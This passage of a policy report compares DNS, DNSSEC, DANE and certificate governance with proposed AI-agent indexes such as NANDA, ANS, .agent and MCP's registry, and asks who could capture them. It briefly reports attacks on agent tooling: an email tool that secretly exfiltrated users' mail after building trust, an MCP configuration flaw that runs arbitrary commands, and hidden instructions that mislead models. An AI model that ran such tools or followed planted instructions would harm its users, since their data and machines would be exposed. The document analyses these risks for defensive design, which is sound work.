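A browser could use DANE to reject a certificate that a CA should not have signed. It would have to refuse any connection for which it couldn't get a DNSSEC answer, since an attacker with a false certificate would otherwise block the lookup. But in an earlier Chrome experiment, 4–5% of users couldn't fetch a less common type of DNS record even though their connection worked. Langley assumed that equipment on their networks caused the failures. DANE would need several such records for each site, and every extra lookup adds delay.

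A browser could also use DANE to accept a key that no CA had signed. Failed lookups matter less here because they affect only the sites that choose DANE. Chrome avoided them by having the site put the DNSSEC records in its certificate, but few sites did this. The DNSSEC root also relied on a 1,024-bit key, and browser makers were trying to eliminate keys of that length because they feared attackers would soon break them. Certificate Transparency logs keep out spam by accepting only certificates from recognised CAs, but anyone can create unlimited DANE keys. Langley thought the key-length and spam problems could be solved, but not soon.

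DANE's supporters have answered much of this criticism. Verisign doubled the length of its root zone key in 2016, and Whisper Security found that 40% of signed generic domains used modern elliptic-curve keys by December 2025. *Against against DNS* (Dukhovni, 2025) agrees that home routers and providers' resolvers often block signed answers, but points out that encrypted DNS now lets browsers bypass them, though not yet everywhere.

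APNIC's *Whither DANE?* (2019) describes another solution, in which the website sends its TLSA record and all the signatures while setting up the connection. The IETF could not agree on the details. According to Educated Guesswork's *DNS Security, Part III*, whose author took a side in that dispute, no browser had adopted this solution by 2021. An attacker can also leave the records out, as with stapled OCSP answers, unless the browser already knows to expect them.

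Key pinning, Langley's alternative for rejecting false certificates, turned out worse than DANE might have. A site using it told browsers to remember its key and refuse any other. Langley was "lukewarm" about pinning and noted that the chat service Cryptocat had locked out its own Chrome users when its CA changed an intermediate certificate. Browser makers have since abandoned it. A DANE record is easier to repair because the site's owner can correct it in DNS. Certificate Transparency succeeded, but it reveals a false certificate only after a CA has signed it. A participant in *Comparisons between CT and DANE* (2014) supported both and called them complementary.

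Let's Encrypt probably hurt DANE's adoption more than any technical fault did, because it offered free certificates that nearly every browser accepted immediately. A site that adopted DANE would still have needed an ordinary certificate for visitors whose software didn't support it, perhaps for decades. It would also have had to keep its DNS records consistent with its certificates, which is awkward when different companies host the DNS and the website.

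Supporters have not answered the objection that DANE would give registry operators power that browser makers could not easily check. Browser makers can drop a bad CA, as they dropped Symantec, and its customers keep their domain names. If Verisign signed false records for .com, browser makers could not reject its signatures without disabling DANE for every .com site. Many registry operators, particularly those that run country-code TLDs, also answer to governments.

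Hoffman and Schlyter point out that a dishonest DNS administrator could probably get a certificate from some CA anyway, so DANE gives a registry operator little new power to impersonate a site. But that certificate would have to appear in public logs before Chrome accepted it, while a false TLSA record shown only to the victim might leave no public trace. So although DANE removes the CAs' power to impersonate sites, in its present form it also removes the best way to catch a registry that does.

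### Mail between servers

DANE has spread in mail, where the ordinary certificate check works badly. To deliver a message to orders@example.org, the sender's server asks DNS for the name of example.org's mail server. If the answer is unsigned, an attacker can substitute the name of his own server, which has a genuine certificate. Mail servers also traditionally send messages unencrypted if the receiving server doesn't offer encryption, so an attacker on the network can force this by deleting the offer. Signed DNS records prevent both attacks because they give the real server's name and key and show that it supports encryption.

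Mail servers also avoid the main problem Langley identified, since they usually run in data centres with connections that don't interfere with DNS lookups. *Why DANE isn't going to win* (2015) is pessimistic about DANE on the web but says its limitations matter far less for mail.

The number of mail domains that use DANE rose from 1.15 million in June 2019 (Dukhovni, 2019, *Update on stats 2019-05*) to about 4.25 million in October 2025, or 18% of signed domains. A few hosting companies account for much of this use. SIDN's *Growth of DANE security for mail slows down* shows that one host, one.com, had 1.2 million of the 2.8 million domains in 2021. DANE takes hosts little work because they publish a record for each mail server, however many customers it serves. The mail servers for those 4.25 million domains belong to only about 16,000 zones.

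The largest mail companies have moved more slowly. Microsoft (2024) made DANE available for mail arriving at Exchange Online in October 2024, but left it off by default. It has postponed giving new customers DNSSEC-ready mail addresses by default until the second half of 2026, citing internal infrastructure work. Microsoft's *MTA-STS and SMTP DANE mode on connectors* announced an option, due by March 2026, that lets senders require DANE for chosen partners and hold their mail if the check fails. In 2021 Gmail used a rival method, MTA-STS, which requires encryption but relies on CAs.

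### How much of DNS is signed

DANE works only on signed domains, and most domains still aren't signed. Dukhovni (2018), in *Some DNSSEC adoption data points, anyone know of more comprehensive surveys?*, reported 5.9 million signed domains. Dukhovni (2026), in *DNSSEC scans for insecure keys*, reported about 25 million, or about 6% of all registrations, though part of the increase may come from better counting. Only about 54,000 of these are among the million most popular websites.

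Signing depends heavily on what registries and hosting companies do by default. In April 2025, 66% of .dk domains were signed, compared with 4% of .com and 0.02% of .cn. The number of signed domains grew by 795,410 between October 2025 and the end of February 2026 (Osterweil, 2026, *DNSSEC, DANE & RPKI Deployments Around the World*), and at that rate signing the rest would take about 180 years.

A DNSSEC signature protects people only if somebody checks it. Roughly a third of internet users have resolvers that check signatures, but the share varies widely even within a country. In early 2025, it was 98% at the Norwegian provider Telenor and 4% at its rival Altibox, which had been turning the checks off.

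Providers have some reason to hesitate before checking DNSSEC signatures. Thomassen (2026), in *Rates of HTTPS misconfiguration vs DNSSEC misconfiguration*, estimates that 1–2% of signed domains have faulty DNSSEC, for example because a signature has expired. If a provider's resolver checks signatures, its customers may be unable to reach these domains. They will probably blame the provider, since the sites still work for people whose resolvers don't check.

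### One key for the world

ICANN keeps copies of the DNS root's key-signing key in tamper-resistant hardware at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community who hold the keys to boxes containing smartcards. At least three of them must normally attend before anyone can use the hardware. At a filmed ceremony every three months, the volunteers help ICANN sign the keys that Verisign will use for the next quarter.

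Changing the root key is much harder than using it, because every resolver that checks signatures has a copy of the public half. ICANN publishes the new key beside the old one, which signs both. A resolver that follows the automatic procedure trusts the new key after seeing it for 30 days. A resolver that misses the change can't verify the root zone after the switch, so its users lose access to nearly every domain name.

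ICANN planned to change DNSSEC's root key for the first time in October 2017 but postponed the change for a year because the data on whether resolvers were ready was too noisy, according to slides from the Finnish network operators' group NOG.FI. The change succeeded on 11 October 2018. ICANN began preparing another for 2021, but the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling. It then generated a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware holding it was nearing the end of its life.

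The replacement, KSK-2024, entered the root zone on 11 January 2025. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* set 11 October 2026 for it to start signing, and slides presented at DNS-OARC, a group for DNS operators, give January 2027 for revoking the old key. Before the switch, ICANN said that more than 95% of the resolvers reporting to it had adopted the new key. That figure is reassuring, but it excludes resolvers that don't report.

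The DNS-OARC slides give an intended interval of three years between key changes, yet the two switch dates are eight years apart. ICANN's caution is sensible, since a mistake could cut off millions of people, but it would be a problem if someone stole the key. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) gives a planned standby period of nearly two years for KSK-2024, so for most of that time resolvers already trusted a replacement. An agent index with a single signing key would need such a spare from the beginning, and an agreed way to switch to it.

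### How CAs use DNSSEC

Since March 2026, CAs have had to check a domain's DNSSEC signatures if it has them. They must do this when they verify who controls the domain and when they read its CAA records, which list the CAs allowed to issue certificates for it. An attacker can therefore no longer get a certificate for a signed domain by forging DNS answers to an honest CA. Domain owners get this protection without any change to browsers.

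DNSSEC would not stop a traffic diversion like the one against KLAYswap, because it protects the address but not the route to it. A domain owner can close this gap with a CAA record that limits CAs to checks made through DNS. Educated Guesswork found in 2021 that few people used this option. DNSSEC also can't stop a hacked CA from issuing false certificates, because the CA can skip the check.

### DANE for agents

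DNS-AID and ANS both use DANE. Williams, who helped write DNS-AID, considers DANE extra protection because a compromised DNS record fails DNSSEC validation. That is true if someone alters the record on its way to the payment agent. But if a thief has the supplier's password at its DNS host, the host will usually sign the false record automatically, and the record will pass validation.

DANE suits agents better than browsers. Many agents run in data centres, like mail servers, and a few extra lookups add little time to a task in which a language model may spend several seconds on each step. Agents also have fewer old systems to support, so designers could require DANE from the start, as Bucknall and colleagues advise for security in general. The supplier would then have to sign its domain and update its fingerprint whenever it changed its key. Dukhovni recommends publishing the next key's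 fingerprint in advance, because a record that doesn't match would block every payment.

If example.org is signed and the payment agent does the DNSSEC checks itself, nobody on the network can hide the TLSA record, because DNSSEC lets the payment agent verify that a record doesn't exist. If example.org is unsigned, the payment agent can verify that it is unsigned, but then has to rely on every CA in the root store.

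An agent system that relied on DANE alone would trust far fewer parties, but it would have almost no way to remove any of them. If the registry operator for .org misbehaves, a supplier with a .org name must either give up the name its customers know or wait for ICANN to replace the operator. Replacing the .com operator could take years because of Verisign's renewal terms, and ICANN has even less power over country-code TLDs.

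A $50,000 payment is safer if the payment agent requires both a certificate from a public CA and a matching fingerprint, as usage 1 does. An attacker who hacked a CA would then also need to falsify the supplier's DNS records. The registry operator could still defeat both checks, since it can redirect the CA's test as well. But if the agent also requires timestamps from public logs, the operator would have to leave evidence that the supplier could find.

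## Where does the comparison with an agent index break down?

Certificates, fingerprints and logs help the payment agent check a name it already has. An agent index may also have to find an agent when the request doesn't name one, and describe what that agent can do. Domain names and certificates offer less guidance on those tasks.

### Ranking

A lookup of a supplier's domain, example.org, has one right answer, which is whatever the supplier published. If a registry operator changes that record, the supplier can prove the change. But if the supplier's shipping agent queries an index for an agent that can book freight for a pallet from Lyon to Hamburg, two hundred agents may qualify, and there is no correct order to compare the results with. The index operator could favour one of them without publishing a false record.

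Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tool listings and required them to call one tool from each pair. When the listings were identical, the models picked a tool about 72 percentage points more often if it came first.

Suppose two freight agents offer the same service at the same price, and the index operator owns one of them. A gap of 72 percentage points means the agent listed first wins 86% of requests and the other wins 14%. If the operator always listed its own agent first, that agent would win 860 of 1,000 requests, compared with 500 if the order were random.

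The real advantage would often be smaller. Wang calls his results provisional, and for one of the models the effect of order disappeared when only one tool covered the region or language the task needed. In an exploratory test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second listing. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a paper on a simulated market, reports that larger models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list of search results. But 60–100% of the time, the same models chose whichever business sent its offer first. An index that forwarded requests could therefore help an agent just by contacting it before its rivals.

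Wang recommends that registries put listings in random order. That works for two tools, but an index with 200 matches still needs a way to choose which ten to return.

One proposal would give this power to registry operators. Under ToolDNS, which Chen (2026), in *AI Tool Discovery at Scale*, describes, the shipping agent sends its request in plain words along with a DNS query for .tools:

1. The .tools servers use a language model to score their categories against the request, and return the best few, such as logistics.tools.
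2. The servers for those categories do the same with their subcategories.
3. The last servers score the individual tools and return the addresses of the best matches.

In a test on 33,688 tools, this cut the number that the system had to examine by 95%, to about 1,600. The reduction is useful, but the system never examined the other 32,000 tools, and the operators of the upper levels decided which ones to exclude. A "designated authority" would maintain .tools, although Chen says that ToolDNS needs no central authority. ToolDNS would also reveal the supplier's plans to every operator along the way.

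After a meeting of 25 industry and government leaders at the RSAC 2026 security conference, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warned that whoever controls discovery controls which agents can be seen. It wants platforms to support at least one open standard, preferably based on DNS. That would stop a platform from making the supplier's agent impossible to look up, but a search service could still rank the agent far down its results.

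Search engines and app stores are closer precedents for ranking than the DNS root. Apple and Google decide which apps to admit to their stores and how to rank them, charge many of them a commission, and compete with some. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own price-comparison service in search results and demoting its rivals. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024, nearly fourteen years after the investigation began. EU law now bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings, but a new agent index would probably be too small at first for that rule to apply.

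The DNS needs a single root, but ranking benefits from several rival indexes, because a shipping agent that can compare their rankings is harder to steer.

### Claims about ability and conduct

When a CA checks who controls a domain, it confirms one fact, and software can easily repeat the check. A claim that an agent books freight reliably takes much longer to test. It can also suddenly become false, because the agent's owner can replace the language model behind it while keeping the same name, key and address.

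The sample record that Raskar and colleagues published for the NANDA Index describes a Salesforce translation agent with a performance score of 4.8 and a "verified" certification, which lasts a year and was issued by Salesforce itself. The design also allows outside auditors and credentials that expire within five minutes. But a short lifetime keeps a claim accurate only if somebody repeats the test, because the issuer can otherwise renew the credential by signing the old result again.

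Public logs would also help less with an agent index than they do with certificates. A domain's owner can spot a false certificate in a log because it knows which certificates it ordered. Nobody has such a list for an agent's abilities. Customers who have used the agent are the most likely to notice a false claim.

*Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes collecting reports on agents' work and ranking the agents by both use and competence. The system would start inside agent marketplaces, whose operators would audit the reports and offer extra exposure as a reward. Such reports are better evidence than an agent's description of itself, but the company that controls the ranking would also control the evidence behind it.

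A good record can also hide a change in conduct. Bucknall and colleagues mention an unofficial tool that let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. It built trust over 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. A log like the one in ANS would have made the tool look safer by showing a long and regular history.

Even accurate claims may not influence a model's choice. In Wang's experiments, a checkable specification made the models about as likely to choose a tool as a single superlative such as "world-class" did. Some tasks came with a tool whose numerical limit was too low, such as an email tool that could reach only 3 of 120 recipients. The smaller model chose the inadequate tool 16% of the time when neither description contained praise, and 51% when that tool's description did. Putting the limits in separate fields and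 removing the sales language raised its share of correct choices from 49% to 88%. Ordinary code could check such limits without a model.

Certificates are therefore a good precedent for proving who made a claim about an agent, but a weak one for deciding whether the claim is true.

### The missing browser

Browser makers could discipline certificate authorities because nearly everyone reached the web through a few browsers. The nearest equivalent for agents is the software that connects them to other agents and tools. Much of it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 as a common format for calling outside tools.

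So far, MCP leaves most of this job to others. Its specification says that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". In Google's experiment with company names in Chrome, most people didn't notice when the names disappeared, which suggests that relying on users' consent provides little protection. MCP's official registry has also put off scanning the code of the tools it lists.

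In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits would run any command in a configuration file, so an attacker who could alter the file could run code on the user's machine. One proposed fix would have let clients start only verified tools. Anthropic replied that the file is meant to be trusted and that application developers are responsible for protecting it. That position is defensible, and the fix would have broken every existing tool launched by a command in the file. But Anthropic's position left each developer to solve the problem separately, whereas a browser maker can protect all its users with one update.

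Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the official kits could warn users by default when an agent connects to an unverified tool. The warning would have to reach a person or a fixed rule in the software, because a model may not act on it. In Wang's exploratory tests, a written warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one model in five.

The companies best placed to act as the browser, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, make the software that connects to other agents but also sell agents of their own. Google has a similar conflict on the web, where it runs a CA and judges competing CAs. But few people choose a browser for its maker's certificates, while an AI company may want its own agent to do the job that a customer is about to give to a competitor's. Such a company has good reason to block agents that steal from its customers, but less reason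 to give a rival's freight agent a fair chance.

A large company can write its own list of trusted issuers and enforce it on all its agents. A small supplier will probably accept whatever list came with its software. This difference weakens the certificate precedent more than any other, because audits and customers failed to discipline CAs until browser makers stepped in.

### Liability

Dyson (2026) argues in *Know your .agent!* that ICANN's hands-off approach suited names because a name does nothing by itself. An agent can negotiate, spend money and sign contracts, but nobody can punish it. She wants every public agent linked to a person or organisation that can answer for it. Dyson was ICANN's founding chair and now advises the Agent Community Foundation, which hopes to set policy for .agent. She discloses that role and says she isn't doing it for money.

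Her most original suggestion is to require liability insurance for anyone who registers a .agent name. An insurer loses money if it approves a bad agent, while the auditors who approved DigiNotar were paid by the company they were judging. An insurer might also charge more after an owner changes the agent's model, which would give owners a reason to report such changes.

A thief's liability insurance might not repay any of the $50,000, because such policies generally exclude deliberate fraud. Insurance works better when an honest freight agent books the wrong ship. Compensation may also be capped. The first guidelines for extended validation, in 2007, required CAs to carry millions of dollars of insurance but let them limit their liability to each person who relied on a certificate to $2,000.

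Dyson expects .agent to serve mostly individuals and small businesses, because larger companies will have contracts with the owners of the agents they use. She accepts that insurance would make names more expensive. The added cost could exclude hobbyists whose agents do little harm, so an index might require insurance only for agents that handle money.

Liability strengthens the case for checking legal identity. This makes ICANN a weaker model, because it mostly leaves registry operators to decide what to require of the people who register names.

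### Decades of research and months of business

Bucknall and colleagues think the comparison between internet protocols and agent protocols is imperfect but useful. Both kinds of protocol let different systems work together and become more valuable as more people adopt them. In both cases, a central group approves the specification but can't force anyone to follow it.

The main difference is that academics developed the early internet over decades, mostly with US Defense Department money, while private companies developed the main agent protocols in months. By February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release, one researcher had counted more than 70,000 possible MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

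The internet's designers could leave security until later because the first users mostly knew and trusted each other. Adding it afterwards took a long time even when the technology was ready:

- **HTTPS:** The standard for encrypted web connections came out in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default.
- **IPv6:** This larger system of internet addresses dates from 1998 and still reaches only about half of users, partly because it doesn't work directly with the old one.
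- **RPKI:** These signed records of which network may announce which addresses help prevent traffic diversions. They only recently reached 50% coverage.

Bucknall and colleagues attribute the eventual success of HTTPS to free certificates, browser warnings, and an order that all US federal websites support it by the end of 2016. They suggest equivalents for agents, such as free automatic scanning of tools and a rule that government agencies use only certified tools.

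MCP already shows signs of the same difficulty. In March 2025 it added an optional way for tools to control access, which relied on clients registering themselves automatically. Developers often got this wrong, and a study found related flaws in 96.6% of the live servers it tested. MCP adopted a different method that November but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

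This doesn't prove that agent protocols will repeat the internet's history, and Bucknall and colleagues say they have not measured a security deficit in MCP. They also acknowledge that concentrated control might help, because a few companies can impose a security rule faster than a large community can agree on one. Apple imposed such a rule on certificate lifetimes.

The internet's history is also a reason not to wait for a perfect design. In the 1980s European governments and large computer makers backed OSI, a rival to the internet's TCP/IP protocols. International committees specified OSI in detail before anyone had built working versions. TCP/IP was simpler and already running, and it spread faster. By the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP.

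Rapid adoption strengthens the case for building in security early, since every new tool makes later changes harder. But some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. HTTPS was ready long before most sites used it, whereas nobody has a reliable way to stop hidden instructions from misleading a language model. An index can require signatures and identity checks from the start, but it will have to add other protections later.

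### Can DNS cope with agents?

The case for replacing DNS rests mainly on how many agents there will be and how often they will change. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) says that a DNS change can take 24 to 48 hours to reach everyone because some internet providers keep old answers for longer than they should. Its source for this figure is a help page from a company that sells DNS services. The paper also says that changes can reach large providers within seconds.

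NANDA's own sample record weakens the argument. Its cache lifetime is one hour, so an agent could use outdated information from the index for as long as from many DNS records. The record also consists largely of ordinary web addresses, which clients have to look up in DNS. If an agent moves to another machine and its web address has to point there, its owner must still update DNS. The owner can avoid this by putting a routing service at a fixed address, but websites already do the same.

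The volume of updates is less of a problem when many parties share it. Raskar and colleagues discuss 10 billion updates an hour, or about 2.8 million a second. They want each section of their index to handle 10,000 a second, so the index would need about 280 sections. DNS already spreads this work much further. If the supplier starts a new agent under example.org, it changes a record on its own DNS servers, and the registry operator for .org doesn't have to do anything.

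Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, offer a different defence of DNS. They work for Verisign, which would benefit if agents relied on domain names. They estimate that one DNS reply can hold everything an agent needs to connect to another:

| Part of the reply | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Agent's web address | 108 |
| Names of its tools | 494 |
| Protocol | 7 |
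| DNSSEC signature | 296 |
| Certificate fingerprint | 35 |
| Other DNS data | 86 |
| **Total** | **1,026** |
| Recommended maximum | 1,232 |

The estimate comes from published web services and MCP servers, because there was little data on working agents. It leaves about 700 bytes for tool names, which is enough for 95% of the measured servers but not for the largest 1%, whose names take up more than 1,900 bytes. Those servers would need a slower type of connection, or could leave the full list out of DNS. AID, another draft filed with the IETF, does the latter by publishing only the agent's address and a few hints in DNS. Agents exchange details of their capabilities after they connect.

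Verisign's estimate doesn't fully answer NANDA's argument, because it measures the size of a reply, not how quickly a change spreads. On speed, Seethiraju and colleagues say only that publishers can choose how long others store their records, which doesn't help when providers ignore that limit. Their method also starts after somebody has chosen an agent, so it doesn't address how to rank agents.

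NANDA's designers have softened the claim that DNS can't cope. In *Upgrade or Switch*, Raskar and colleagues describe how DNS could send changes to resolvers as they happen, with a target of reaching them worldwide in under a second. They estimate that upgrading existing systems would take 12 to 18 months and replacing them would take three to five years, and they expect some combination of the two. *NANDA Adaptive Resolver* (2025), which adapts the existing DNS resolver for agents, describes its requirements as "purely speculative".

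Scale therefore does little to weaken the DNS precedent. The supplier's invoicing agent can keep one address for years, even if its owner moves it between machines every day. Agents that need a new public address every few seconds would test the precedent better, but neither side has measured how common they are.

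## Who could run an agent index, and how could each be captured?

A university project, the domain name industry, a foundation of AI companies and Singapore's government have all started work on an agent index or on rules for one. Some engineers would rather have no central operator. Each group promises openness, and most would gain something from running an index. If the wrong party took control, it could raise a supplier's fees, delete the record of the supplier's invoicing agent or refuse to correct a false one.

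### A consortium at MIT

Singh and colleagues want a consortium to run a neutral switchboard at MIT. Their best argument is that a university doesn't sell agents, so it has less reason than an AI company to favour particular agents.

The July 2026 internet draft from the same project includes no consortium, board, members, votes or budget, and it leaves the switchboard out of the protocol. Raskar and colleagues instead give rules for individual registries. In IETF drafts, a "must" is binding, while a "should" allows exceptions for good reasons.

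- A registry must not present a record as authoritative just because it accepted the registration.
- Its administrator must not transfer a record on the strength of a brand claim or an unauthenticated support request.
- It should check the evidence behind each record and publish its policy for doing so.
- It should offer a way to settle disputes, and avoid giving an organisation's name to whoever asks first.

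Under these rules, an honest administrator would have to refuse a thief who emailed the registry, claimed to be the supplier and asked it to point the invoicing agent's record at his own server. But the draft gives nobody the power to punish a dishonest administrator, and Raskar and colleagues list the governance of registries, public logs and auditable recovery procedures as open questions.

The most likely route to capture is a default setting. Clients choose a registry in their own configuration, and the draft defines no way for registries to exchange records, so a bakery listed in one registry is invisible to clients that use another. Bakeries will register where most clients look, which will draw more clients to the same registry. A company that supplied popular agent software could make its own registry the default, attract most bakeries and clients, and then raise prices without violating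 any requirement in the draft.

NANDA's defenders can reply that a registry matters less than it used to. A client that already knows a company's DNS route uses it directly, and it can check a registry's record against the proof file on the bakery's website. If the registry misbehaves, the bakery can publish its agent in DNS. This is a good answer for anyone who owns a domain, but the draft also covers people who have only an email address. They would depend on both a registry and their email provider, which has to confirm that they control the account.

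*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes an identifier for AI systems that write research papers. Its one-paragraph governance plan is more complete than anything in the NANDA draft. A non-profit would run the registry, with a board drawn from publishers, databases, AI developers, universities and research integrity bodies. Members would pay annual fees, lookups would be free, and the non-profit would arbitrate disputes. It would also publish its software and all its data, so others could audit the registry or restart it elsewhere. These rules are untested because AICID is still a prototype, and they include no procedure for removing a bad board.

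### The domain name industry

GoDaddy claims to have founded the Agent Name Service (ANS), and it already runs an ANS registry. In *ANS*, a slide deck for a meeting of ICANN's contracted registries and registrars, Bladel (2026) describes the system as "subject to existing governance (ICANN, IETF, CA/B)". He fears that two or three companies will otherwise build closed systems with app-store fees and opaque rules. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argues in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that the internet already has the blueprint.

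The best argument for this route is that the institutions already exist. They have contracts and dispute procedures, and a supplier can use the domain it already owns. A new consortium would take years to build equivalent arrangements, and might never succeed.

Existing governance covers only part of ANS. ICANN's contracts cover the domain name, and the CA/Browser Forum's rules cover the public certificate. ANS also needs a registration authority, a private CA and a log. The IETF may one day approve a standard for these, but it doesn't police the companies that use its standards. Until someone creates the forum that Courtney and colleagues imagine, no outside body can expel a bad registration authority.

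GoDaddy is the most obvious company to capture this arrangement. It sells domains and certificates, registers agents and awards them a "verified" badge. If customers' software began to require that badge, GoDaddy could set the terms on which suppliers do business. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name, and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It* points to the industry's commercial interest. Bladel's slides compare about 350 million registered domain names with an estimate of more than a billion agents by 2030, which shows how large that interest could be. One domain can hold many agents, so the industry won't sell a billion new names, but it could profit from selling far fewer. Bladel also asks his audience to promote ANS at ICANN and the CA/Browser Forum, where many of the companies that sell names and certificates already have votes.

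Infoblox and GoDaddy (2026) say that "no single or small group of vendors, registries or platforms" should decide how people name, find or verify agents. They describe GoDaddy as a co-author of ANS and a significant contributor to it, rather than its founder, and they want independent companies to build their own versions of it.

Both standards are also moving to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In May it launched a project for DNS-AID, the rival design that Infoblox started (Linux Foundation, 2026), and in June it announced that it intended to launch ANS (Linux Foundation, 2026). Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents* quotes the foundation's promise that ANS will work without "proprietary registries or centralized control". The move should stop GoDaddy from changing ANS alone, but GoDaddy could still run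 the dominant registry, just as Verisign runs .com even though DNS is an open standard.

### A community registry for .agent

Dyson wants more supervision than ICANN provides. She argues that companies shouldn't write the rules for agents they profit from, and that a good .agent registry could require disclosures and audits for public agents, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for public companies.

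She criticizes ICANN as a regulator because it leaves each registry to decide what to check. For example, anyone can buy a .org name, although many people associate the ending with non-profits. She also points out that Anguilla sells .ai names to technology companies and Tuvalu earns money from .tv, but these examples are weaker because both are country-code domains that existed before ICANN. She is more convincing about ICANN's advisory committee for ordinary users, in which she took part. She writes that it struggled to interest people because domain names matter little to most of their lives. An agent index could also struggle to interest people, unless its mistakes cost them money.

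The Agent Community Foundation would set policy for .agent, while a company, Open Agent Registry, would hold the contract with ICANN. Agent Community accepts that its applicant is a company like any other, but says the difference lies in "whether anyone can take the keys away". It promises public records, binding registration rules and a voice for every verified member, with equal standing regardless of size.

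The plan doesn't explain how members would take the keys away from the company. The foundation would need a legal right to replace the company, and ICANN would have to approve the new operator. Without that right, the company could keep the contract even after falling out with the community it was supposed to serve.

Funding is another weak point. Dyson puts the cost of applying at $500,000 or more and asks readers for donations. If .agent goes to auction, the community will need far more, and a rich backer might want influence in return. Some of the community's supporters also sell AI products. In May 2026 Dyson named Alibaba Cloud as a supporter, but a company that lists Alibaba Cloud's website as its own has since applied for .agent too.

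A company could also try to capture the membership. Joining is free and, according to the group's founder, takes less than a minute. ICANN's management worried about the same thing in 2000, when any group could sign up its supporters to vote. Verifying members before they vote would make this harder, but whoever set the verification standard would help choose the voters.

Agent Community proposes sharing that power. Outside partners would do much of the verifying, and the standard wouldn't be limited to .agent names, so the supplier could stay at example.org and ignore .agent. That protects the supplier from a bad .agent registry, but it also gives the registry less power to enforce the insurance and disclosure that Dyson wants.

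### A foundation of AI companies

The Agentic AI Foundation (2025), or AAIF, calls itself a neutral and open home for agent software. The Linux Foundation set it up in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic gave it MCP and the official registry of MCP tools. If agents and tools keep using MCP, that registry could become an agent index without anyone choosing it for that role.

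Speed is the strongest argument for this arrangement. The foundation's main members make the software that most agents run on, so they could quickly build a new security rule into their products.

They also hold nearly all the votes. Bucknall and colleagues found that the AAIF's charter allows at most eight "platinum" members, and the same eight have held those places since the launch: Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one director, while the gold members share one and the silver and associate members have none. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new gold members and 79 new silver ones, which brought the total to 146, but the 138 members outside the platinum tier had at most one director among them.

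Other foundations under the Linux Foundation share power more widely. Two of them are the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after software for running large online services, and the PyTorch Foundation, which does the same for a popular machine-learning toolkit. The table applies their rules to the AAIF's eight platinum members and the gold and silver members that joined in February.

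| Board seats | AAIF's rules | CNCF's rules | PyTorch's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 platinum members | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 18 gold members | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 79 silver members | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Associate members, developers and technical bodies | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **9** | **18** | **19** |
| Platinum share | 89% | 44% | 42% |

The eight companies would lose their majority under either of the other sets of rules. They also appoint the AAIF's whole technical committee. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto new projects, changes to the charter and any increase in the number of platinum members.

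Control of MCP is even tighter. Two lead maintainers hold "ultimate authority" over it for life, and only they can propose changes to how the project is governed. One of them chairs the AAIF's technical committee. PyTorch has a lead maintainer with similar authority, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove him. Contributors to Kubernetes, a CNCF project, elect its steering committee to two-year terms.

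If the MCP registry favoured a freight agent from one of the eight companies, a smaller rival could propose a fix, but it couldn't vote on it or remove anyone who rejected it. The people who decide MCP's technical direction all work for those eight companies. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that anyone has abused this power, but they note that the AAIF lacks the CNCF's written commitment to neutrality, which rejects "pay-to-play" decisions.

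Defenders can argue that a fast-growing project needs a few people to keep it coherent, and that the founders will give up some control later. Bucknall and colleagues answer that only the three-year veto has an end date. Dissatisfied developers could also copy MCP's code and start a rival, but the companies most able to back one already belong to the AAIF.

The Agentic AI Foundation does accept work from companies that aren't platinum members. In October 2026 it took on four more projects, with contributions from two such companies, Alibaba and Hugging Face, as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Contributing code doesn't give a company votes, though.

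Each year, the IETF randomly picks ten volunteers from its regular participants to choose people for many of its senior posts. Twenty eligible participants can start a process to remove a leader. These rules prevent any company from buying a permanent seat, but large companies still influence the IETF by paying staff to take part. The most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32–42% of its drafts in the 2010s.

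### Governments

In November 2026, Singaporean MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and what its owner has authorised it to do. She modelled it on Singpass, the state's digital identity system. The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* reports that the government has not decided whether to build one. Jasmin Lau, the minister who replied, said the government would work with industry first and "step in" where companies left gaps.

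Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to test whether DNS can be used to identify and track AI agents. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* reports that in October the four companies demonstrated a "Chain of Trust" for verifying agents during transactions across platforms. A separate government agency is building an internal registry that links each public agency's agents to a responsible officer.

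A government can link an agent to a person or company under a court's jurisdiction. Lau points out that an agent acting for us cannot answer for us. Tin's registry would also record what an agent may do, which a certificate for example.org doesn't show. Before sending $50,000, the payment agent could then check that the supplier had authorised this particular agent to collect invoices.

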